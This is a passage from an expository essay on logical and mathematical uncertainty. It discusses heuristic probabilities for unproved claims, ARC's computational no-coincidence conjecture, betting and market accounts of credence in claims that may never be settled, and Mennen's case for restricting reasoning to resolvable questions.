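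For cubes alone, a similar argument gives the wrong answer. There are about N² pairs of numbers up to N, and the sum of two cubes of that size has roughly a 1/N² chance of being a cube. Each doubling of N should therefore add about the same number of solutions, so there should be infinitely many. In fact there are none, because the equation has algebraic structure that the count leaves out.

To prove that Antihydra never halts, it would be enough to show that odd values never make up more than two thirds of the total, without proving that the parities are random. Nobody knows how to prove this bound, but it is weaker than what is probably true, which leaves more room for a proof than Conway's argument suggests.

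### Coincidences and reasons

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, we would expect to find an explanation. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) describes how he applies this to Goldbach's conjecture. He argues that a counterexample would be an outrageous coincidence, and that experience with primes suggests no reason for one, so we should believe the conjecture.

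Eric Neyman turned a version of the principle into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns circuits that take 3n bits, return 3n bits and are reversible, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit counts as surprising if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each would have about a 2^−n chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so we would expect about 2^n such cases. The chance of none is about e^(−2^n), which is below 10^−440 for n = 10. But some circuits have no such cases for a clear reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

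The conjecture states that some fast program can check explanations of this kind. The program receives a circuit and a string of advice. It must accept every surprising circuit when given the right advice, which must be fairly short, and it must reject 99 per cent of random circuits whatever advice it is given.

If we replaced 99 per cent with 100, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that every true statement of propositional logic has a short proof in some proof system. Most computer scientists think this claim is false. The 99 per cent version allows the program to accept some circuits that are not surprising, so an accepted explanation is evidence that a circuit is surprising rather than proof.

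Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of ZFC, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that are surprising by luck. Refuting it would also be hard, since, as *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out, a refutation would imply that P and NP are different. Under an additional assumption, the paper also shows that the conjecture implies a stronger version, in which the error rate can be as low as we like but the program may take far longer to run. The paper's author is inclined to think the conjecture false. One of the conjecture's supporters replied that the stronger version also seemed plausible to him.

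The Alignment Research Center took up the question because it wants to explain why trained neural networks behave as they do. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a shift in 2025 to the more concrete aim of predicting a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs.

Chaitin holds that some mathematical facts, such as the digits of Ω, are true for no reason. These digits may seem to violate the no-coincidence principle, but they don't, because they are not coincidences. A digit that has a 1/2 chance of being 1 is not a coincidence if it turns out to be 1. It is also unsurprising that the first k digits form a particular string, even though that string had a chance of about 2^−k, because one of the 2^k possible strings has to be right and it takes about k bits to write down which.

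Jacob Hilton, another supporter of the conjecture, explains that the principle allows for luck of this sort. Ten bits can specify any one of about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance, we should expect around ten of them to occur for no particular reason. Only a number far above that needs an explanation.

Christiano and colleagues make this quantitative. They expect a good estimator, once it has seen all the relevant arguments, to give a true sentence of k bits a probability not much below 2^−k. The sentence "Antihydra halts" is short, since the machine's table takes only about 56 bits. If it were true, it would be true despite odds of about 2^95,000,000,000 to one against it. Someone who accepts the principle would then expect to find a pattern in the parities that explained why.

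If Antihydra runs forever, the coin-flip argument may be the whole explanation. Christiano and colleagues think the same of the heuristic argument for the twin prime conjecture. On this view, which Conway shared, a statement can be true for a reason we understand and still have no proof.

The principle remains unproved. Christiano and colleagues do not see what techniques could rule out a grand coincidence for even one general statement about the natural numbers. The Alignment Research Center reports that some researchers share its intuition and others do not.

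### When numerical evidence misleads

*The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021) argues that no number of checked cases is enough to justify belief in a general claim. Two well-known failures support this.

The first is Franz Mertens's 1897 conjecture that a certain sum, M(x), lies between −√x and √x for every x above 1. To calculate M(x), each whole number from 1 to x is counted as 0 if it is divisible by a square larger than 1. Otherwise, it is counted as 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The conjecture holds for every x up to 10^16, but Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that it fails for infinitely many x, although nobody has found a specific one.

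A coin-flip model correctly predicts that the Mertens conjecture, |M(x)| < √x for all x > 1, is false, because a running total of random +1s and −1s goes beyond ±√x infinitely often. But the model also predicts that the total is outside these limits about a fifth of the time, and no violation has been found up to 10^16. The model is wrong about how soon the conjecture fails because the primes have a structure that keeps M(x) unusually small.

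The second failure concerns the logarithmic integral li(x), which estimates the number of primes up to x by integrating 1/ln t, the approximate chance that a number near t is prime. In every computation so far, up to about 10^19, li(x) is larger than the true number of primes. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that which of the two is larger switches infinitely often. In 1933, Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the first switch comes before 10^(10^(10^34)), a bound known as Skewes' number. Later work found that a switch occurs near 1.4 × 10^316.

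In this case a better model explains the numerical evidence. In 1994, Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak assumed the Riemann hypothesis and a further conjecture under which certain waves in the distribution of primes behave as if they were independent. They calculated that the number of primes up to x exceeds the estimate li(x) for only about one x in four million, on a logarithmic scale. So we should expect no reversal up to 10^19, and none has been found.

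The same analysis explains why, up to a given number, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 usually outnumber those that leave remainder 1, a bias that Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853. Mathematicians found a reason for the bias, as Gowers's principle predicts, but their proof still depends on unproved assumptions.

These examples suggest asking how many exceptions a random model predicts among the cases nobody has checked.

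| Claim | Checked up to | Exceptions that a random model predicts beyond this | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antihydra never halts | 2^38 steps | Chance of any below 10^−28,000,000,000 | Open |
| Every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes | 4 × 10^18 | Chance of any below 10^(−10^14) | Open |
| M(x) lies between −√x and √x | 10^16 | Infinitely many | False |
| li(x) exceeds the number of primes up to x | About 10^19 | Infinitely many, but very rare | False |

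The longer Antihydra runs without halting, the less likely it is to halt, because its counter has further to fall. Exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture also become less likely as numbers grow, because an even number near 4 × 10^18 should be a sum of two primes in about 10^15 ways, and larger numbers should have still more. The Mertens conjecture bounds a sum by √x, which grows only as fast as the sum's fluctuations, so each new range of x brings another chance of an exception, however many cases people have checked.

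### Searches for contradictions

We expect both Antihydra and the 215-state machine that searches ZF for a contradiction to run forever, but nobody has a useful coin-flip model for the ZF search. If each new proof had the same small, independent chance of ending in a contradiction, the machine would be certain to halt, and so would a similar machine for any other theory. Christiano and colleagues mention the same flaw in a crude estimator that treats a general claim as a huge conjunction of independent claims, and so gives almost every general claim a probability of 0.

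Proofs in ZF are very far from independent. If ZF's axioms are true of some collection of objects, no proof leads to a contradiction, but if one proof does lead to a contradiction, so do infinitely many others.

Running the machine for longer does not help much either. Suppose ZF is consistent, and add to it the false axiom "ZF has a proof of a contradiction with up to a googolplex symbols". ZF can refute this axiom, but Friedman's bound implies that any refutation is astronomically long. A machine that searched the new theory for a contradiction would halt, but only after running far longer than anyone could watch. Until then, it would have found no contradiction, just like the machine for ZF.

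*The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* treats consistency statements as essentially like statements about primes, and holds that we should doubt both until we have a proof or a reliable intuition. The two kinds of statement differ when it comes to heuristic estimates, because number theorists can often build a random model of the primes and test it against numerical data.

Confidence that ZF is consistent has to come from other sources, such as set theorists' fairly clear picture of the sets the axioms describe and a century of use without a contradiction. Some other systems failed much sooner. Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's system in 1901, eight years after Frege published the first volume on it, and Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser found one in Alonzo Church's early logic in 1935, three years after it appeared. ZF's longer record counts in its favour, but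 a handful of cases cannot support a precise probability, let alone one as extreme as the estimate for Antihydra.

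## Do unresolvable claims matter to a bounded reasoner?

Gödel gave an example of a mathematical claim that seems to have a probability. The claim is that for every n above 1, at least one digit between the nth and the n²th decimal digits of π is not 0. He thought its probability approached 1 as we checked more values of n. MacFie recounts that the logician George Boolos doubted whether it made sense to ask when the probability would pass 0.999. If we model the digits as random, the probability passes 0.999 once we have checked n = 2, because the chance of an exception at n = 3 or later is about 1 in 100,000. But if nobody ever proves or refutes the claim, it is unclear what a credence of 0.999 means.

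### The price of a bet that may never pay

A credence is often interpreted as a fair price for a bet. The standard bet in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* has two outcomes, true and false, but a mathematical claim may never be settled. The meaning of the price then depends on what the bet pays if the claim stays open forever.

| Rule for a one-dollar ticket | Value if someone proves the claim | Value if someone refutes it | Value if neither ever happens | What a fair price estimates |
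|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on proof | $1 | $0 | $0 | The chance of a proof |
| Pays now, and the holder returns the dollar on refutation | $1 | $0 | $1 | The chance that no refutation ever appears |
| Refunds the price if the claim is still open at a deadline | $1 if before the deadline | $0 if before the deadline | The price paid | The chance that an answer by the deadline would be a proof |

An example is the claim that R never halts, where R is the program that searches PA for a theorem about itself. If only PA-proofs count, a bettor who trusts PA would pay nothing for a ticket on this claim under the first rule and a full dollar under the second. Under the third, any price is fair because the buyer always gets the money back.

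Bruno de Finetti, who developed the betting account of probability, thought it irrational to bet on something if nobody would ever find out whether it was true. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014) formalize this view in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*. They conclude that all rational degrees of belief are probabilities, but that some probabilities do not represent uncertainty relevant to a decision.

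If betting tickets pay only when a claim is proved, their prices need not obey all the usual probability axioms. Weatherson (2001), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, gives the example of bets on whether O. J. Simpson murdered his wife. Winning tickets pay with interest, so the bettor loses nothing by waiting. It may still be sensible to offer less than 50 cents each for a ticket on guilt and a ticket on innocence, because the truth may never come out.

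The same can happen with a digit of Ω that PA does not settle. Suppose someone prices "the digit is 0" and "the digit is 1" at 30 cents each. PA proves that one of the two is true, so a ticket on "the digit is 0 or 1" pays a dollar at once and costs a dollar. A bookmaker who tries to exploit these prices by buying both 30-cent tickets and selling the third for a dollar loses 60 cents, because he has to pay out the dollar immediately and his own tickets never pay.

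If the two prices were 60 cents each, the bookmaker could use the opposite strategy, selling both tickets for $1.20 and buying the third for a dollar, which he would get back at once. He would never owe more than a dollar on the tickets he sold, so he would be at least 20 cents ahead. As *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* points out, the betting argument supports only half of the addition rule. The prices of two incompatible claims must not add up to more than the price of "one or the other", but they may add up to less.

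Weatherson keeps the addition rule and changes the logic. Under his rules, a ticket on "A or B" pays only when a ticket on A or a ticket on B does, so the ticket on "0 or 1" could also cost 60 cents. This matches intuitionistic logic, in which a proof of "A or B" must include a proof of A or a proof of B. He proves that prices are coherent under these rules exactly when they satisfy a version of the probability axioms in which "A or not A" can have a probability below 1. His theory drops the assumption that every bet is eventually settled, but it keeps logical omniscience, since his bettors still recognise everything that follows in intuitionistic logic.

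A logical inductor keeps the classical rules by valuing tickets by what they would pay in plausible worlds. It values the tickets on 0 and 1 at a dollar together, even though both might never pay. Its credence in an unsettled digit therefore shows how the digit's price fits with other prices, and does not estimate what a buyer will collect.

### Measuring incoherence

In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) return to Savage's problem of betting on a remote digit of π. They ask how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking or computing. By the usual betting standard, a price of 10 cents for "the digit is a 7" is incoherent whatever the digit is.

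They discuss two existing strategies. One relaxes the rules about which combinations of claims must have probabilities, much as Garber and Gaifman did. The other uses I. J. Good's "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who withholds information from the statistician. For example, the stooge could pick random points in a square and report how many fall inside the largest circle that fits in it, without revealing that each point has a π/4 chance of doing so. The statistician could then learn about π from the counts by ordinary conditioning. But this strategy breaks the rule that a reasoner should use all the available evidence.

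The stooge would be less help with Ω. He could feed coin flips to the universal machine and count the runs that halt, but he generally could not tell whether an unfinished run would ever halt.

Seidenfeld and colleagues propose accepting that people are incoherent about mathematics and measuring how incoherent they are. A rate of incoherence is the loss a bookmaker can guarantee, divided by the size of the bets. Suppose a person will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if a binary digit is 0, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if it is 1. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets gains 20 cents whatever the digit is. The rate is 10 per cent if we measure the size of the bets by the tickets' total face value of two dollars. The person can remove this loss without knowing the digit by cutting both prices to 50 cents.

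A bookmaker who knew that the digit was 1 could still sell them the ticket on 0 for 50 cents, a loss of 50 per cent. If the digit belongs to π, the person can compute it and so become less incoherent. For a digit of Ω that no accepted theory settles, nobody can calculate this loss or collect it. The measure then applies only to how consistent the person's prices are with one another.

### Paying by a later prediction

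A market can also pay bettors without knowing the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which people report predictions in turn, with some chance that the market closes after each report. When it closes, it pays all but a few participants according to how close their predictions were to the final one, measured by cross-entropy. If the final prediction is 90 per cent, for example, a prediction of 90 per cent has a penalty of 0.47 bits and a prediction of 50 per cent has a penalty of 1 bit.

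The final participant has seen the earlier reports, so their better-informed prediction can be used in place of the truth. A credence then has a clear meaning as a forecast of what a better-informed person would say. In mathematics, how well this works depends on how well informed the later participants are. If they all share a mistaken intuition that some theory is consistent, the market will reward people for repeating that mistake.

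### Betting on a game

In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) want prices that don't depend on a chosen formal theory. They object that logical induction does not explain why we should trust one theory over another. They would prefer a market in which theories earn trust by making money.

A ticket on a Σ1 claim, such as "program p halts", can pay a dollar when p halts. A ticket on a Π1 claim can pay the dollar now and require the holder to return it if a counterexample appears. But no finite observation can confirm or refute "p halts on infinitely many inputs", so neither kind of ticket works for that claim.

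Checking such claims on larger and larger finite ranges can give the wrong answer. For example, it is false that there is a largest whole number, or formally, "there is an x such that for every y, x ≥ y". But if we allow only numbers up to t, the claim is true for every t, because x = t works. A ticket on this claim, valued in this way, would always be worth a dollar.

Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no program can assign values to tickets that approach 1 for every true sentence and 0 for every false one, if the sentences include all Σ4 sentences or all Π4 sentences, which have four alternating layers of "there is" and "for all". The statement that a ticket's value approaches 1 needs only three layers, because it means that for every margin there is a time after which the value always stays within that margin of 1. If this were equivalent to the truth of the sentence, we could reduce four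 layers to three, which is impossible in general. The same argument rules out scoring rules whose computable scores approach the score the truth would give.

By Shoenfield's theorem, the impossibility actually begins at two layers, since no program's guesses end up right for every Π2 sentence.

Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore let the payout depend on a game, adapted from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. The Verifier holds the ticket and defends the sentence, and the Falsifier attacks it:

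- If the sentence begins "there is an x", the Verifier names a finite set of numbers, and the sentence becomes the claim that at least one of them works.
- If it begins "for every x", the Falsifier names a finite set, and the sentence becomes the claim that all of them work.
- When no such phrases are left, a calculation checks the claim, and the Verifier wins a dollar if it is true.

In the example of the largest number, the Verifier might name 5 and 1,000. The Falsifier then names 1,001. Both of the Verifier's numbers are smaller, so the Verifier wins nothing. The Falsifier can always win by naming a number larger than all the Verifier's.

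The game covers every sentence of arithmetic, however many layers the sentence has. The impossibility theorem does not rule it out, because the payout depends on the players' skill as well as the sentence's truth. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a market in which programs trade tickets and play these games. They prove that the prices converge, and claim that a sentence's price approaches a dollar whenever some program can win as Verifier against every other program. They call such sentences constructively true, after the view in the philosophy of mathematics that proving something exists requires a method for finding it.

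Some true sentences are not constructively true. One example is "for every program p, there is a time t such that p either halts by time t or never halts." In the game for this sentence, the Falsifier names a program, the Verifier names a time, and the Falsifier wins by naming a later time at which the program halts. A program that always named a late enough time would solve the halting problem, so no program can win as Verifier against every opponent. No program can always win as Falsifier either, because whichever program it names, some Verifier is hard-coded to name a late enough time. The claim about prices therefore does not apply to this sentence, although PA proves the sentence in a few lines.

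The claim is also too strong as stated. If a Π2 sentence is true, a program can win as Verifier by searching for a suitable number after the Falsifier moves. If it is false, a program can win as Falsifier with a counterexample built in. If the claim held, the market's computable prices would therefore approach the truth for every Π2 sentence, which contradicts Shoenfield's theorem.

The proof fails because it assumes that a buyer with a winning strategy eventually gets paid. The rules let players pass for as long as they like, so that they have time to compute their moves. If p never halts, someone with a ticket on "p never halts" is paid only after the Falsifier names a time, and the Falsifier may never do so. We could force players to move by a deadline, but then the ticket would become a bet on what programs can find before the deadline, and a Verifier could lose on "p halts" just because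 p halts too late.

### Mennen's distinction

Alex Mennen, who has written about logical induction, argues that a bounded reasoner may not need credences in unresolvable claims. He separates questions we know how to settle, given enough computing power, from questions we don't know how to settle even then. The first group includes whether a large number is a product of exactly two primes, and what the first decimal digit is of Graham's number, an integer far too large to write out. The second includes the Collatz conjecture and the twin prime conjecture.

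Mennen uses "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about questions that a known procedure would settle, and "mathematical uncertainty" for uncertainty about all other mathematical questions. Σ1 claims are a borderline case because a procedure is sure to settle them only if they are true. He groups them with mathematical uncertainty because they raise much the same difficulties.

He argues that only logical uncertainty has practical use, because physics appears to be computable. If we cannot predict an event because we lack mathematical rather than physical knowledge, some computation would supply the missing knowledge. For example, an eavesdropper could read an encrypted message by trying every key, but does not have the time.

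He therefore suggests changing a logical inductor so that it opens trading in a sentence only after the deductive process proves that the sentence is resolvable. Of the two programs from earlier that look for contradictions in PA, the one that checks proofs of up to a googolplex symbols would have a price, because PA can prove that its search ends, but the one that checks all proofs would not. No program can identify all the independent sentences, but this market does not need to, because trading in a sentence stays closed until there is a proof that it is resolvable.

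Mennen hopes that restricting the sentences will allow guarantees with deadlines, since he considers guarantees about the distant future useless in practice. He does not claim that this change would improve the inductor's predictions. The proof that a logical inductor has no computable rate of convergence relies on sentences that may never be settled. For a resolvable sentence, a reasoner can always wait for the search to finish and adopt the answer. A useful guarantee would have to ensure that the reasoner's credences are accurate long before then, and Mennen's argument does not supply one.

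### Can a finite version do the same work?

A commenter replied to Mennen that general claims help us reason about particular cases. For example, n objects have n! permutations, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. To find the first digit of the number of permutations of 100 objects, a program that counted them one by one would have to count about 9.3 × 10^157. Using the general formula, we can calculate 100! almost immediately and see that the first digit is 9.

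Mennen answered that we could resolve the formula for any particular n by counting the permutations. We could also use the claim that the formula holds for every n up to 10^100, which is resolvable and covers every case anyone is likely to calculate. A reasoner that had checked only small cases could put its credence in this claim instead of the claim about all n.

But the reasoner would still need general claims to find proofs. The usual proof of the formula is that any of the n objects can come first, and the rest can then follow in (n − 1)! orders. This works for every n, so limiting n to 10^100 doesn't help. The general axiom "PA is consistent" also shortens proofs of finite consistency statements. The commenter accepted that probabilities might be the wrong tool for general claims, but insisted that a reasoner must use such claims somehow or lose to others that do. He suggested judging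 a reasoner only on claims like "this program prints X in the first N steps", while letting it use any general claims that help.

People also use their confidence that a conjecture is true to judge whether it has a reasonably short proof. Mennen replied that a system that learns which heuristics are reliable could use this one as an intermediate step. The system would still need only a credence that a short proof exists, which is a resolvable claim.

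A contributor to the discussion *How, exactly, to deal with logical uncertainty is an unsolved problem, no?* argues that anyone choosing a computer security system meant to last needs to estimate how likely it is that P = NP. P = NP is the claim that if a program can check a problem's answers in polynomial time, some program can also find them in polynomial time. But knowing whether P = NP wouldn't settle whether a particular system is secure. If P = NP, the fastest attack might still take n^100 steps on an n-bit key. For a 256-bit key, this is 2^800 steps, far more than trying all 2^256 keys. If P and NP differ, a particular system may still be weak.

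In Mennen's finite version, the question is whether any attack program up to a certain size has a reasonable chance of breaking keys of the length in use within a given time. We could in principle answer this by running every such program. The question is also closer to what the designer needs to know, though evidence about P = NP may help answer it.

Consistency seems harder to replace, because a single contradiction lets a theory prove anything. Suppose a theory has a 1,000-symbol proof that some program prints 7 within a million steps, but the program prints 3. If each step takes about 100 symbols to verify, the theory also has a proof of about 100 million symbols that the program prints 3. Combining the two proofs gives a contradiction only slightly longer than that. So if the theory has no contradiction of up to 10^30 symbols, its proofs of any readable length are correct about every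 run we could realistically carry out, though it might still prove false claims about what programs eventually do.

For a digit of Ω, the natural finite question is whether that digit of the running total is 1 after N steps. The answer may differ from the true digit. But if physics is computable, no machine could reliably display the true digits of Ω for us to bet on. A machine could display the running total, the subject of the finite question.

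Another objection is that we may want to know whether a program ever misbehaves. Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam and runs a billion steps a second. The claim that it won't open all the gates at once in its first 10^20 steps covers more than 3,000 years. The easiest way to establish this finite claim may be to prove that the program never opens all the gates at once. If nobody can find such a proof, a credence in the finite claim is still enough to decide whether to use the program.

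The finite version may not be enough if the consequences never end. If physics is computable, a calculation can predict the state of the world at any given time, but it may not be able to determine whether something will ever happen. Suppose we could build a device that searches for contradictions in PA, causes a disaster if it finds one, and can't be switched off. Any time limit leaves out the endless period after it. For someone who cares equally about disasters at all times, whether to build the device depends on their credence that the search never succeeds, even though nobody may ever be able to confirm that.

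For someone who gives less weight to later times, a finite version of a claim can almost replace the unbounded one. Under the second rule in the table of tickets, a ticket on "this search never succeeds" gives its holder the use of a dollar until the search finds a contradiction. At 5 per cent annual interest, the first hundred years account for more than 99 per cent of the present value of keeping the dollar forever, so the ticket's price is almost the same as that of a ticket covering only the next century.
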